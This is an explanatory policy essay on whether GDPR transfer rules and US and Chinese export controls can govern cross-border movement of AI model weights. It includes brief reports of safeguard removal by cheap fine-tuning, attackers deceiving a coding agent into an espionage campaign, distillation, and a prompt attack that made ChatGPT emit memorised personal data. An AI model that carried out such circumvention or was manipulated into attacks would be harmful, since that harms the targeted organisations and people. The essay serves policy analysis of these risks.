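# Data-transfer law and export controls as ways to govern AI model weights across borders

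## What model weights are and how they cross borders

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a set of files. Nearly all the data in them is weights, the numbers that the developer adjusted step by step to improve the model's answers while training it on large amounts of text, code and images. Anyone who obtains the files can copy them and send them abroad like any other files, and whoever receives them can run the model without the developer's involvement.

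Governments have begun to ask whether law can control that movement. Two bodies of law already deal with things that cross borders as copies. One is the law on transfers of personal data, best known from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The other is export control, which the United States extended to some model weights for the first time in January 2025. The important question is whether a rule borrowed from either could limit proliferation (the spread of a dangerous capability to people or states that did not have it) or would only regulate business between companies that intended no harm.

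### What is in the files, and what it takes to run them

A single weight has no meaning on its own. The model's architecture, a comparatively short specification, sets out how to combine the weights with the user's text, through a very long series of multiplications and additions, to produce a reply. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the weights and architecture together "the entire, functioning model". Training is expensive but happens once, and the trained weights can then be copied for almost nothing.

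Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how large a model's weights can be. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (used here to mean weights), stored at 4 bits each. That comes to 11.2 trillion bits, or 1.4 terabytes. A line carrying 10 billion bits a second can transfer them in just under 19 minutes.

The real files are somewhat larger, presumably because the format stores scaling factors alongside the 4-bit numbers and parts of the model stay at higher precision. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put them at 1.56 terabytes, which adds about two minutes to the transfer. Over a 100-megabit office connection, the files would take a day and a half. They would also fit on a single portable drive, so they could be moved without a network.

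Running the model takes software and chips as well. The software is free, and the open-source project vLLM had a working version on the day Moonshot published the weights. The chips are the harder part because they must hold all the weights in memory at once. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X, and warns that the model "can barely fit" in one eight-chip B300 server. The model needs at least sixteen chips if they are Nvidia's B200.

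Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that the danger of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and modifying the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. However, Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips and so has an interest in the claim, reported running K3 the day after its release for $64 an hour on 32 Nvidia H100s, an older chip missing from vLLM's list. A modest criminal group could pay that price, which comes to about $1,500 a day. Modifying a model of this size takes more money and skill than running it, so the argument holds better for modification than for use without modification.

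### Holding the weights and using a hosted model

Most people who use AI models never hold a copy of the weights. They have hosted access, meaning the model runs on someone else's computers and they reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). The Harvard Law Review essay describes how the user sends a prompt over the internet and gets back an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code.

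Every exchange therefore passes through the provider, which can refuse requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for signs of abuse and close them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such monitoring among the safeguards that help developers cut off malicious users, but warns that some misuse is hard to detect and that filters are vulnerable to some attacks. A provider can also withdraw a model from all users at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026 with its two most advanced models after a directive from the US Commerce Department.

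People who have a model's weights can use it without going through the provider. Tse and colleagues note that a developer who publishes a model loses the ability to restrict access, monitor use and roll back the release. This loss is permanent, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later. A company can also fix a flaw in its hosted model for all users at once, but people who hold the files may never install the corrected version.

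Anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but this behavior is stored in the weights, so further training on a small set of new examples, called fine-tuning, can remove it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes are enough.

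Gomes also objects to drawing the line at possession, because researchers broke the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model too. They needed as few as ten examples and less than 20 cents, because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service. The objection is fair, and it shows that a hosted model is not automatically safe. But a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the examples, change the terms or stop selling, and nobody can do any of that with a downloaded file.

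A group that runs downloaded weights on rented chips still depends on the company that owns the chips, which could ask questions or end the contract. This is a control over computing power in which the model's developer has no part, and it doesn't apply to groups that own their chips.

### Six routes to another country

Governments care about weights because of what a model can do, and there are more ways to acquire that ability than to acquire the file. Hacking is one well-measured ability. Shortly before Moonshot published the K3 weights, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to get through. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that K3 completed the intrusion once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded six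 or seven times in ten, with their providers' safeguards switched off for the test. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

A capability like that can reach a country that lacks it in six ways:

1. Licensed deployment abroad. The developer, or a cloud company working with it, installs the weights on servers in another country with its government's permission. The file crosses the border into known hands, and the remaining danger lies in what the recipient does with it and how well it guards it.

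2. Hosted access. The weights stay at home and only the answers travel. That can be enough to do harm: in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had deceived its coding agent into running an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. By the estimate that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The group held none of Anthropic's weights, and Anthropic was able to detect the campaign because it was running on Anthropic's own service.

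3. Distillation. Someone puts an enormous number of questions to a hosted model and trains another model on the answers, so that some of the abilities carry over without the weights. Anthropic has often warned, the Harvard Law Review essay notes, that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted capabilities from its models in this way. Each single question can look like ordinary use.

4. Theft. An intruder or an insider copies the weights of a closed model. Thieves do not apply for licences, so the law can act here mainly by requiring developers to protect the files.

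5. Open publication. The developer posts the weights for anyone to download, and no recipient exists whom a government could vet beforehand. On the day the K3 files appeared, Willison found seven companies already selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models.

6. Independent training. Developers in the other country build a comparable model themselves, and no weights cross the border. Few countries can. Gomes cites figures that give the United States about three quarters of the world's AI computing-cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. But China's DeepSeek trained its R1 model, which it presented in January 2025 as a rival to the leading closed systems, while under severe US restrictions on chips.

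A rule about moving weight files applies directly to licensed deployment, open publication and theft. It does not cover hosted access or distillation unless lawmakers broaden the definition of a transfer to include a model's outputs, and it does not cover independent training at all. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) discuss several measures against proliferation, including securing the weights, restricting access to selected users, limiting open release, and preventing the training of dangerous models. They favor acting early because it becomes very hard to prevent the use of powerful weights once malicious actors or the public have them.

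Using one route can also make another easier. Once a model's weights are openly published, anyone who sets up a server can offer hosted access in their country, and distillation reduces the work of independent training. Gomes argues that closing one route without offering a supervised alternative pushes demand into the others, where nobody monitors it. For weights, the evidence for this is suggestive at best. It consists largely of cases of chip smuggling (one network that US prosecutors broke up had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors) and of employees using chatbots their companies had banned. These cases show that people evade restrictions, but not how many would-be users of a dangerous model would find another way to get one. Whether a partial control is worth having depends on that number.

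### Two bodies of law with different aims

Data-transfer law preserves people's rights when their data is sent abroad. Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, out of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Its purpose, according to the European Commission's *Rules on international data transfers*, is that "the protection travels with the data". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the three grounds for a transfer. The first is an adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that the destination protects personal data well enough. Without one, the sender can supply safeguards, such as standard contractual clauses that bind the recipient to European standards, or binding corporate rules within a group of companies. Otherwise, the transfer must fall under one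 of the regulation's exceptions. In the *Schrems* judgments of 2015 and 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements for sending data to the United States. It found that US surveillance law allowed access beyond what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective remedy. Most other privacy laws set conditions on transfers for the same purpose, though *Local Privacy Laws in a Globalized World* (2026) notes that California's sets none.

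Export controls deny an item to certain users and uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which require a licence to send listed items to particular destinations or recipients, or for particular purposes. In January 2025, the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion framework, added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the list and sorted countries into tiers. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In the opening pages, BIS says that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyber attacks and assist mass surveillance. It also expects large economic and social benefits from these models in the hands of "validated entities operating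 under secure conditions". Because the same weights could do harm or good, the rule restricts them according to who would receive them.

Data-transfer law therefore protects the people described in the data, while export control protects people who may be harmed by the item's use, most of whom are not in any such records. If a French hospital sends patient records to a contractor in Seoul, a data-protection regulator checks whether the patients keep their rights there and can complain to someone if the contractor abuses the records. Whether the contractor might attack a power grid is outside the regulator's concern. It is a central concern for a licensing officer reviewing a shipment of model weights, who has little interest in whether the model has memorised a patient's address. A recipient of weights could meet every condition in Chapter V and still use the model to write malware.

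Data-transfer law sometimes applies to AI models themselves. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Geopolitical fragmentation, the AI race, and global data flows* describes a case in which South Korea's data-protection commission ordered the Chinese payments company Alipay to destroy AI models that contained personal information sent to China in breach of Korean law. The commission issued the order because of the personal information in the models, not because of their capabilities.

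The comparison is still useful, because both bodies of law regulate copies that cost almost nothing to make. Export control was designed for goods that have to be shipped. Its best-known attempt to restrict software came in the 1990s, when the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and limited its export. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that academic publications and open-source software spread the knowledge anyway, industry objected, and by 2000 the US government had largely dismantled the restrictions.

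Data transfers often involve no physical shipment to inspect, and regulators cannot track every copy of a customer database, so data-transfer law regulates the parties to the transfer. It provides for advance approval of countries and companies, binds recipients by contract and holds the sender responsible. Since the 2020 *Schrems* judgment, a company relying on standard contractual clauses must itself check whether the destination country's law undermines those clauses, and must add protections or suspend the transfer if it does. An export regime for weights could borrow these techniques.

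Data-transfer law and export controls work better for some goods than for others. If 99 of 100 exporters obey the GDPR, the law has protected most of the people it is meant to protect. But if one of 100 companies holding a dangerous model lets its copy onto the internet, anyone with enough chips can run it, even if the other 99 guard theirs. The risks then spread "internationally and irreversibly", as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it.

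## Whether model weights are already personal data

If a model's weights count as personal data, Chapter V of the GDPR already restricts their export. A European developer would need a legal ground to send them out of the European Economic Area, and lawmakers would not have to write an export rule for models. European authorities disagree about whether weights count as personal data.

Language models learn from web pages, news reports and forum posts full of names, and they can sometimes repeat what they learned. Their weights may therefore be personal data, even though a file of several trillion numbers doesn't look like personal data in the way a customer list does.

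### The European Data Protection Board's test

In September 2024 Ireland's data-protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national authorities sit, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such models are not always anonymous and that authorities must judge each one separately.

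A model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice cannot be anonymous, because it exists to supply information about that person. An ordinary language model is a harder case, because it is not designed to give out personal details but may have "absorbed" some in its weights. The EDPB considers such a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone will extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not.

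Both likelihoods must be "insignificant", given all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB sets no numerical threshold. The word comes from the EU Court of Justice, which treats the risk of identification as insignificant when the law forbids identifying the person or when doing so would take disproportionate time, cost and labour.

The likelihood of extraction must also be insignificant for every person in the training data, not just on average. Suppose a model was trained on text about 100 million people and reliably outputs the home addresses of 100 of them. The average chance of extraction is one in a million, but the model still fails the test because extraction is close to certain for those 100 people.

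The difference between extraction and querying is important for exports. A company that hosts a model can filter its answers, and the EDPB accepts that measures on outputs may reduce the chance of obtaining personal data through queries, but notes that they may do nothing against a person with direct access to the model. Authorities may therefore reach different conclusions about an internal model that only employees can use and a public one that unknown people can attack in unknown ways. A model that counts as anonymous while it stays on its developer's servers could lose that status once the developer hands over the files.

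The developer has to supply the evidence. The EDPB advises authorities to look at four parts of the model's design:

- how the developer chose its sources, and whether it left out unsuitable ones
- whether it removed or disguised personal data before training
- whether its training method limits memorisation, for example through differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record can change the weights much
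- what it did to keep personal data out of the model's answers

Authorities should then look at audits and at tests against known attacks, such as membership inference, an attempt to determine whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The EDPB warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to that attack. It also wants documentation, including who ran the tests, how they ran them, and the ratio of training data to parameters. If an authority can't confirm from this evidence that the developer's measures worked, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted any personal data from the model.

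### Hamburg's case that a model stores nobody's data

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, the data protection authority (DPA) of the German state of Hamburg reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), based on how these models handle text. Before a model processes a sentence, software splits it into tokens, which are usually shorter than words, and turns each into a number. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these fragments identifies anyone, and the weights record only how fragments tend to follow one another. After "Mü", for instance, "ller" is more likely in some contexts than "he", which would form "Mühe", the German word for effort.

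The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, examination answers and vehicle identification numbers, among other things, as personal data. The Hamburg DPA argues that each of these points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one, whereas a statistical relation between "Mü" and "ller" points to nobody. It also rejects the comparison with encryption, because the right key recovers an encrypted text exactly, but no key restores a model's whole training set.

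On this view, a model generates each answer anew, and a name in the answer doesn't prove that the name was in the weights. The GDPR applies when the model is trained on personal data and when a prompt or an answer contains some, but storing the model on a server is "not relevant under data protection law". If so, copying the model to another server, at home or abroad, wouldn't be relevant either. Denmark's authority had taken a similar position in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

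The argument that single tokens identify nobody would also exclude ordinary digital documents from personal data. Single characters identify nobody either, and a computer stores a reference letter as a series of numbers, but the letter is still about a person. Whether weights are personal data depends on whether information about a person can be recovered from the way the numbers are arranged. The complete training set doesn't have to be recoverable, since one person's address is personal data on its own. The EDPB similarly says that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a form only a machine can read.

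The Hamburg DPA's better argument is about the effort extraction takes. It contends that attacks on a model require expertise, time and access to the training data to check the results, and that breaking through a developer's safeguards may be a crime in Germany. If so, extraction would not be a means anybody is reasonably likely to use. This is partly an empirical claim, and researchers have tested it.

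### What researchers have extracted

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. The researchers confirmed the copying by matching the output against nine terabytes of text from public datasets. Queries costing about $200 yielded more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, about 17 per cent contained memorised personal information, such as names and contact details.

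The Hamburg DPA replies that the $200 covers only the queries and leaves out the expertise, the working time and the comparison with all that text. That is true of the researchers, who had to prove that the model was copying, but someone who wants a telephone number can check it by calling. The Hamburg DPA also relies on developers to block each attack once it becomes known. OpenAI can do that for a model on its own servers, but not for a copy on someone else's.

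Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues used the weights directly in a later experiment, reported in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They split books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage, and used the model's probabilities to calculate how likely it was to produce exactly the next 50. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the likelihood was above one half for passages covering 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book.

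That standard is demanding. Reaching one half requires an average likelihood of about 98.6 per cent per token, because the likelihood of the whole continuation is the product of the likelihoods of its 50 tokens. A model that had learned only the general patterns of English novels would fall far short of that, so such matches are not coincidence. However, the models reproduced little of most of the other books the researchers tested.

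The Harry Potter result is also weak evidence that a model would memorise a private person's address, because the internet holds so many copies of the novel. In a blog post, the Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) concluded that a language model contains only the few pieces of personal data that appeared often enough in training for it to memorise them. Most people who appear that often are public figures, but the GDPR protects them too. The Hamburg view is contested even in Germany, where the federal data-protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), stated when opening a consultation on AI models that they can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

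Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases, where a claim can depend on whether the weights contain a copy of a work. Two courts ruled on this within a week of each other in November 2025. In London, Getty Images argued that Stability AI had in effect imported infringing copies of its photographs by making the weights of its image model available in the United Kingdom. The High Court accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but rejected the claim because the weights did not store or reproduce the photographs.

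The music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which OpenAI's models had output almost word for word in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that their presence in the weights was itself a reproduction, even if they were stored as probabilities spread across many parameters.

The two rulings rest on different evidence, so they conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court found memorised works in the weights and the London court did not. Neither ruling decides what counts as personal data, but the Munich court's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg DPA's, since song lyrics also enter a model as tokens that mean nothing individually. If weights can contain song lyrics, they can presumably also contain a sentence about Mia Müller.

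### Personal for one holder and not for another

A model might contain such sentences even though the company receiving it has no realistic way to extract them. The Court of Justice addressed a comparable situation in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), a case that did not involve AI. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB) invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each commenter's name with a code that only the SRB could match to the name. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, decided that Deloitte had received personal data.

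The Court held that pseudonymised data, which can be linked to a person only with separately held information, is not necessarily personal data for every holder. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, provided that it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters in some other way, such as by cross-checking.

A developer would find it difficult to rely on this ruling to send weights abroad freely. According to the full judgment, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, data that is impersonal in itself can become personal when its holder makes it available to somebody with reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The data is then personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the sender. An exporter therefore has to consider whether the recipient has the means to identify people.

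Weights also differ from the comments sent to Deloitte in that the sender has no separate key to withhold. VISCHER suggests treating memorised data as pseudonymised, with the prompt as the key. If that is right, everyone who receives the weights also receives the means to extract the data, because anyone can type a prompt. The recipient may not know which prompts work, which could still make extraction unlikely in a particular case, but it can try as many as it likes, without filters or monitoring.

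Two months after the judgment, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, and a later recipient's ability to identify the person would not by itself change that. This second part would have removed the obstacle that the Court's judgment creates for exporters. The proposal would have helped model developers less than companies that only store or pass on models, because a developer has the training data and the expertise, and so is better placed than almost anyone to extract what its model memorised.

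The change has not become law. A majority of member states' delegations wanted to delete it, according to a note from the Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate. The EDPB and the EDPS also objected. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that they wanted the law to define what personal data is "instead of what it is not". On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

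The Council wants a new article on pseudonymisation in its place. A June draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) includes a paragraph on passing pseudonymised data to a third party who has, or can obtain, the means to identify people. This is similar to a company sending out weights. Supporters of the Commission's version were disappointed. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that the test based on each holder's own abilities remains only in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation without creating obligations.

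The European Parliament has not yet settled its position. Rudl expects it to do so in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and the final negotiations can begin only after that. *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (LDH, 2026) shows that campaigners are still pressing legislators to resist the package. For now, the existing definition of personal data applies to weights, together with the Court's interpretation of it and the EDPB's test.

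### A French developer sends its weights abroad

Suppose a Paris company has trained a general-purpose model on web text and wants to run it on another firm's servers, in a country for which the Commission has made no adequacy decision. Its engineers find in testing that the model will complete the telephone numbers of a few dozen private individuals. Under the EDPB's test the model is not anonymous, so giving the hosting firm a copy of the weights means giving it personal data.

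The company first needs a lawful basis for processing the data, which it would need even if the weights never left France. It then needs a ground for the transfer under Chapter V, most likely standard contractual clauses. These require the hosting firm to process the data only on the company's instructions, keep it secure, pass it on only under equivalent protection, and return or delete it when the contract ends. The people whose numbers are in the model can enforce many of these terms, although most will never learn that they are in it. If the servers belonged to the company's own subsidiary, the company could use binding corporate rules instead.

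Besides signing the clauses, the company must examine whether the destination's law would undermine them, for instance by giving the security services access without effective limits. If it would, the company must add protections that solve the problem or not send the files. Encryption, the usual remedy, works for a stored backup but less well for a model in use, because the server normally has to decrypt the weights to run them.

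The GDPR's exceptions to its transfer rules are of little help. The company can't ask everyone who appears in a large part of the web for explicit consent, and the exception for a company's own compelling interests covers only occasional transfers that affect a limited number of people. If the hosting firm wanted to offer the model as its own product, the EDPB would also expect it to check whether the developer had trained the model lawfully.

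Some of these duties would help against proliferation, because a hosting firm that must secure the files, keep them from third parties and eventually delete them is less likely to let a dangerous model leak. But the law sets the required level of security by the risk to the people whose data is involved, and here that data is a few dozen telephone numbers. The procedure does not require the company to find out whether the model can break into a corporate network or help somebody make a pathogen, and the clauses, the assessment and the exceptions would be the same if it could do both.

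The company could also avoid Chapter V altogether by removing the telephone numbers and other personal details from its training data, retraining the model and documenting that extraction no longer works. If the authority agreed that the new model was anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to the weights, and the company could send them to any recipient in any country without breaching data-protection law. The new model would be as good at hacking as the old one, because that skill doesn't depend on the personal details that were removed.

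Chapter V would not cover some dangerous models. A model that predicts how mutations change a virus can be trained on viral genomes and laboratory measurements, which contain nothing about identifiable people. A sports club's chatbot that has memorised its members' names and addresses falls under the full regime, though the only harm it could do is disclose them. The largest general-purpose models are trained on so much of the web that many would probably fail the EDPB's test, so Chapter V may well cover some models with dangerous capabilities. But it would cover them because they contain personal data, and would allow their transfer to any recipient that could protect that data.

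## How export rules decide which weights are controlled

Officials have to identify dangerous models before an export rule can restrict them, and they can't do that by looking at a file of several trillion numbers. They can use a measurable proxy for danger, such as the amount of computation that went into a model, or they can name dangerous models individually. The United States tried the first approach in its diffusion framework of January 2025 and the second in its June 2026 directive to Anthropic. A Chinese draft of October 2026 combines several measures.

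### The American line at 10²⁶ operations

In the diffusion framework, the Bureau of Industry and Security added entry 4E091 to its control list to cover the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. An operation is a single multiplication or addition. It would take 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 290 days to reach that total.

BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model". It relied on research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the compute, and on the general agreement that more compute improves performance if the architecture stays the same. But architectures rarely stay the same for long. BIS left room to adopt a better measure if one appeared.

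The threshold reflects how far models had spread by January 2025 as much as what they could do. BIS thought that smaller models had already "shown concerning capabilities", but it expected a control on their weights to fail because the weights were on servers all over the world and foreign developers had comparable models. It set the threshold at the next generation, which government experts thought would make threats to national security significantly easier to carry out.

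To show how to count operations, BIS uses a simple network of N weights. Passing one item of training data through it takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or 2N operations. Working out how to correct the weights takes twice as many, 4N. Each item therefore costs 6N operations, and D items cost 6ND. For a language model, the items are tokens. Many large models are sparse, meaning that each token passes through only part of the network, and for them N is the number of active parameters, the ones a given token uses:

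training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 300 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is ten per cent below the 10²⁶ threshold, so the developer could send the weights abroad without a licence under 4E091. Training on another 5.6 trillion tokens would make the weights subject to the control, though the model might be hardly any more capable.

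### Fine-tuned, distilled and foreign models

Under 4E091, the operation count includes a model's original training and everything after it, so developers can't avoid the compute threshold by restarting the count with each new version. A company that fine-tunes a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations gets another controlled model, however little training it adds.

If a company trains an open model further, its version stays outside the control, even if kept private, unless the extra training exceeds 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the training operations, whichever is higher. (BIS gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵ in its introduction, but the control-list entry is binding.) For example, if a company adds 3 × 10²⁵ operations to an open model of 8 × 10²⁵, it exceeds the limit, and the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ puts its private version under control. If it added only 2.4 × 10²⁵, the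 total would still be above 10²⁶, but it could export the model freely.

Distillation is harder to regulate, because a small model can acquire abilities that took far more compute to create. To account for this, BIS adds to the student model's total if more than a tenth of its training operations use unpublished data from a single teacher model. The total then includes the operations used to generate that data and, if the teacher is a closed model, the operations used to train the teacher. A student with 10²⁴ training operations of its own that learned mainly from a closed teacher trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have a legal total above 2 × 10²⁶, and its developer would need a licence to export it.

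This provision is sensible but easy to get around. Published data doesn't count, so a student model trained on a public collection of the teacher's answers would not be controlled. The provision also depends on honest reporting, because the student's weights don't reliably show where its training data came from. The foreign laboratories that Anthropic accuses of distilling its models are unlikely to declare the teacher's compute on a US licence application.

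As written, the rule also covered models trained outside the United States if the developer used advanced chips subject to US export rules, as BIS found that many foreign developers did. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulation, includes a note that extends this to foreign models after fine-tuning or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), so a developer could not have avoided the rule by moving the last stage of training to other chips.

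### A threshold that rises with open models

BIS saw no point in controlling a closed model if anyone could download a better one, so it exempted closed models below a second, moving threshold. This threshold was the compute needed to train a model as capable as the best open one using the most efficient published methods. Capability was measured by the score on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. If matching the best open model would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, companies could have freely exported any closed model trained with fewer. The developer of the open model could be of any nationality, so a strong enough release from a Chinese company such as Moonshot would have loosened the American control.

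The threshold can rise but not fall, because BIS specified that better training methods should not lower it. This gives exporters certainty, but the control covers less and less of what it was meant to cover. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in January 2027, and a model that had it would be well below the threshold.

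The exemption's wording also doesn't match its purpose. In its introduction, BIS describes the exemption as covering closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", but the binding text compares compute. BIS observed that closed developers had unpublished methods that produced more capable models with the same compute. A developer with such methods could train a model much more capable than any open one while using fewer operations than published methods would need to match the best open model, and the exemption would have covered it.

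### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that are banned from export or need an export licence. The commerce ministry's Announcement 48 (商务部, 2026) lists 23 of them under AI. The draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not access through an API, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

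According to 荣's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the magazine South Wind Window, the core technology of a large model would need a licence if it meets any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world

上游新闻's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a reprinted commentary from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, gives the same figures. The compute threshold matches the American one, which may not be a coincidence. In May 2025 the state think tank 赛迪智库 translated the main parts of the diffusion framework in *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), hoping to help Chinese government departments.

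A model's training data can also bring it under the draft. Exporters would need a licence for models trained on China's "important data" and could not export those trained on "core data", a more sensitive class. 上游新闻 reports that these rules would apply to models of any size. As under the GDPR, the treatment of the weights depends on the data used to train them, but the purpose here is to protect the state.

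Other prohibitions depend on a use or a specific ability. One would stop companies from exporting high-performing agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Similar technology for ordinary business would need only a licence. In answers to journalists, 商务部 (2026) also named AI-driven technology for generating and altering malicious code, which could do harm in the hands of "non-state actors or malicious entities". AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities is on the restricted list.

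These last two items come closest to controlling a dangerous capability directly. It is less clear how far they extend to general-purpose models, because any strong coding model can write some malicious code and find some vulnerabilities.

荣 reports that the draft sets performance thresholds for agents. An agent system is restricted if, for example, it can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps with 80 per cent accuracy and complete 90 per cent of the steps, or if it can choose among at least 200 outside tools and combine three or more of them, each with 90 per cent accuracy. A further set of conditions, which includes beating 90 per cent of humans on standard game benchmarks, might restrict the technology behind programs that play *StarCraft II*. Much of this would regulate lawful business, since a good office assistant could pass the agent capability tests as easily as a hacking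 tool. 荣 expects those tests to affect productivity agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu.

The announcement did not itself prohibit or restrict anything. It opened a comment period that ended on 15 November, and it set no date for the final catalogue. But it did impose a temporary duty to register, which took effect at once and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. According to 商务部, exporters must register a listed technology before they:

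- transfer its ownership abroad, for instance by selling the intellectual property
- license it from China for use abroad
- let a foreign party become its owner or controller
- export it in any other way that the ministry specifies

Exports that had begun but were not complete also need to be registered. The item on foreign control fits Manus, an agent developer that moved from China to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities ordered the parties to cancel the deal in April 2026, and according to 荣, the case helped push the government towards its new export policy.

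Exporters decide for themselves whether the list covers their technology. They then report the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing, according to 上游新闻. Registration lets the government see who is receiving the technology, but it doesn't stop a company from exporting.

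### Where compute and size disagree

A model can fall below the compute threshold but exceed the parameter threshold. 科技日报's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 was the largest open model in the world at its release. A sparse model of the same size, 2.8 trillion parameters, might use 50 billion of them for each token and train on 30 trillion tokens (illustrative figures, not Moonshot's). Training it would take 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the model would exceed the Chinese parameter threshold by 40 per cent.

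| Illustrative model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | At least 10²⁶ operations? | At least 2 trillion parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 300 billion | 300 billion | 50 trillion | 9 × 10²⁵ | No | No |
| Larger general-purpose | 400 billion | 400 billion | 50 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No |
| Sparse | 2.8 trillion | 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes |
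| Specialised in biology | 10 billion | 10 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | No | No |

Parameters are easier to verify than training tokens, because an inspector can count the parameters in the model's files, while the number of tokens appears only in the developer's records. But parameter count is a poor guide to ability, because a developer can make a model very large and train it very little.

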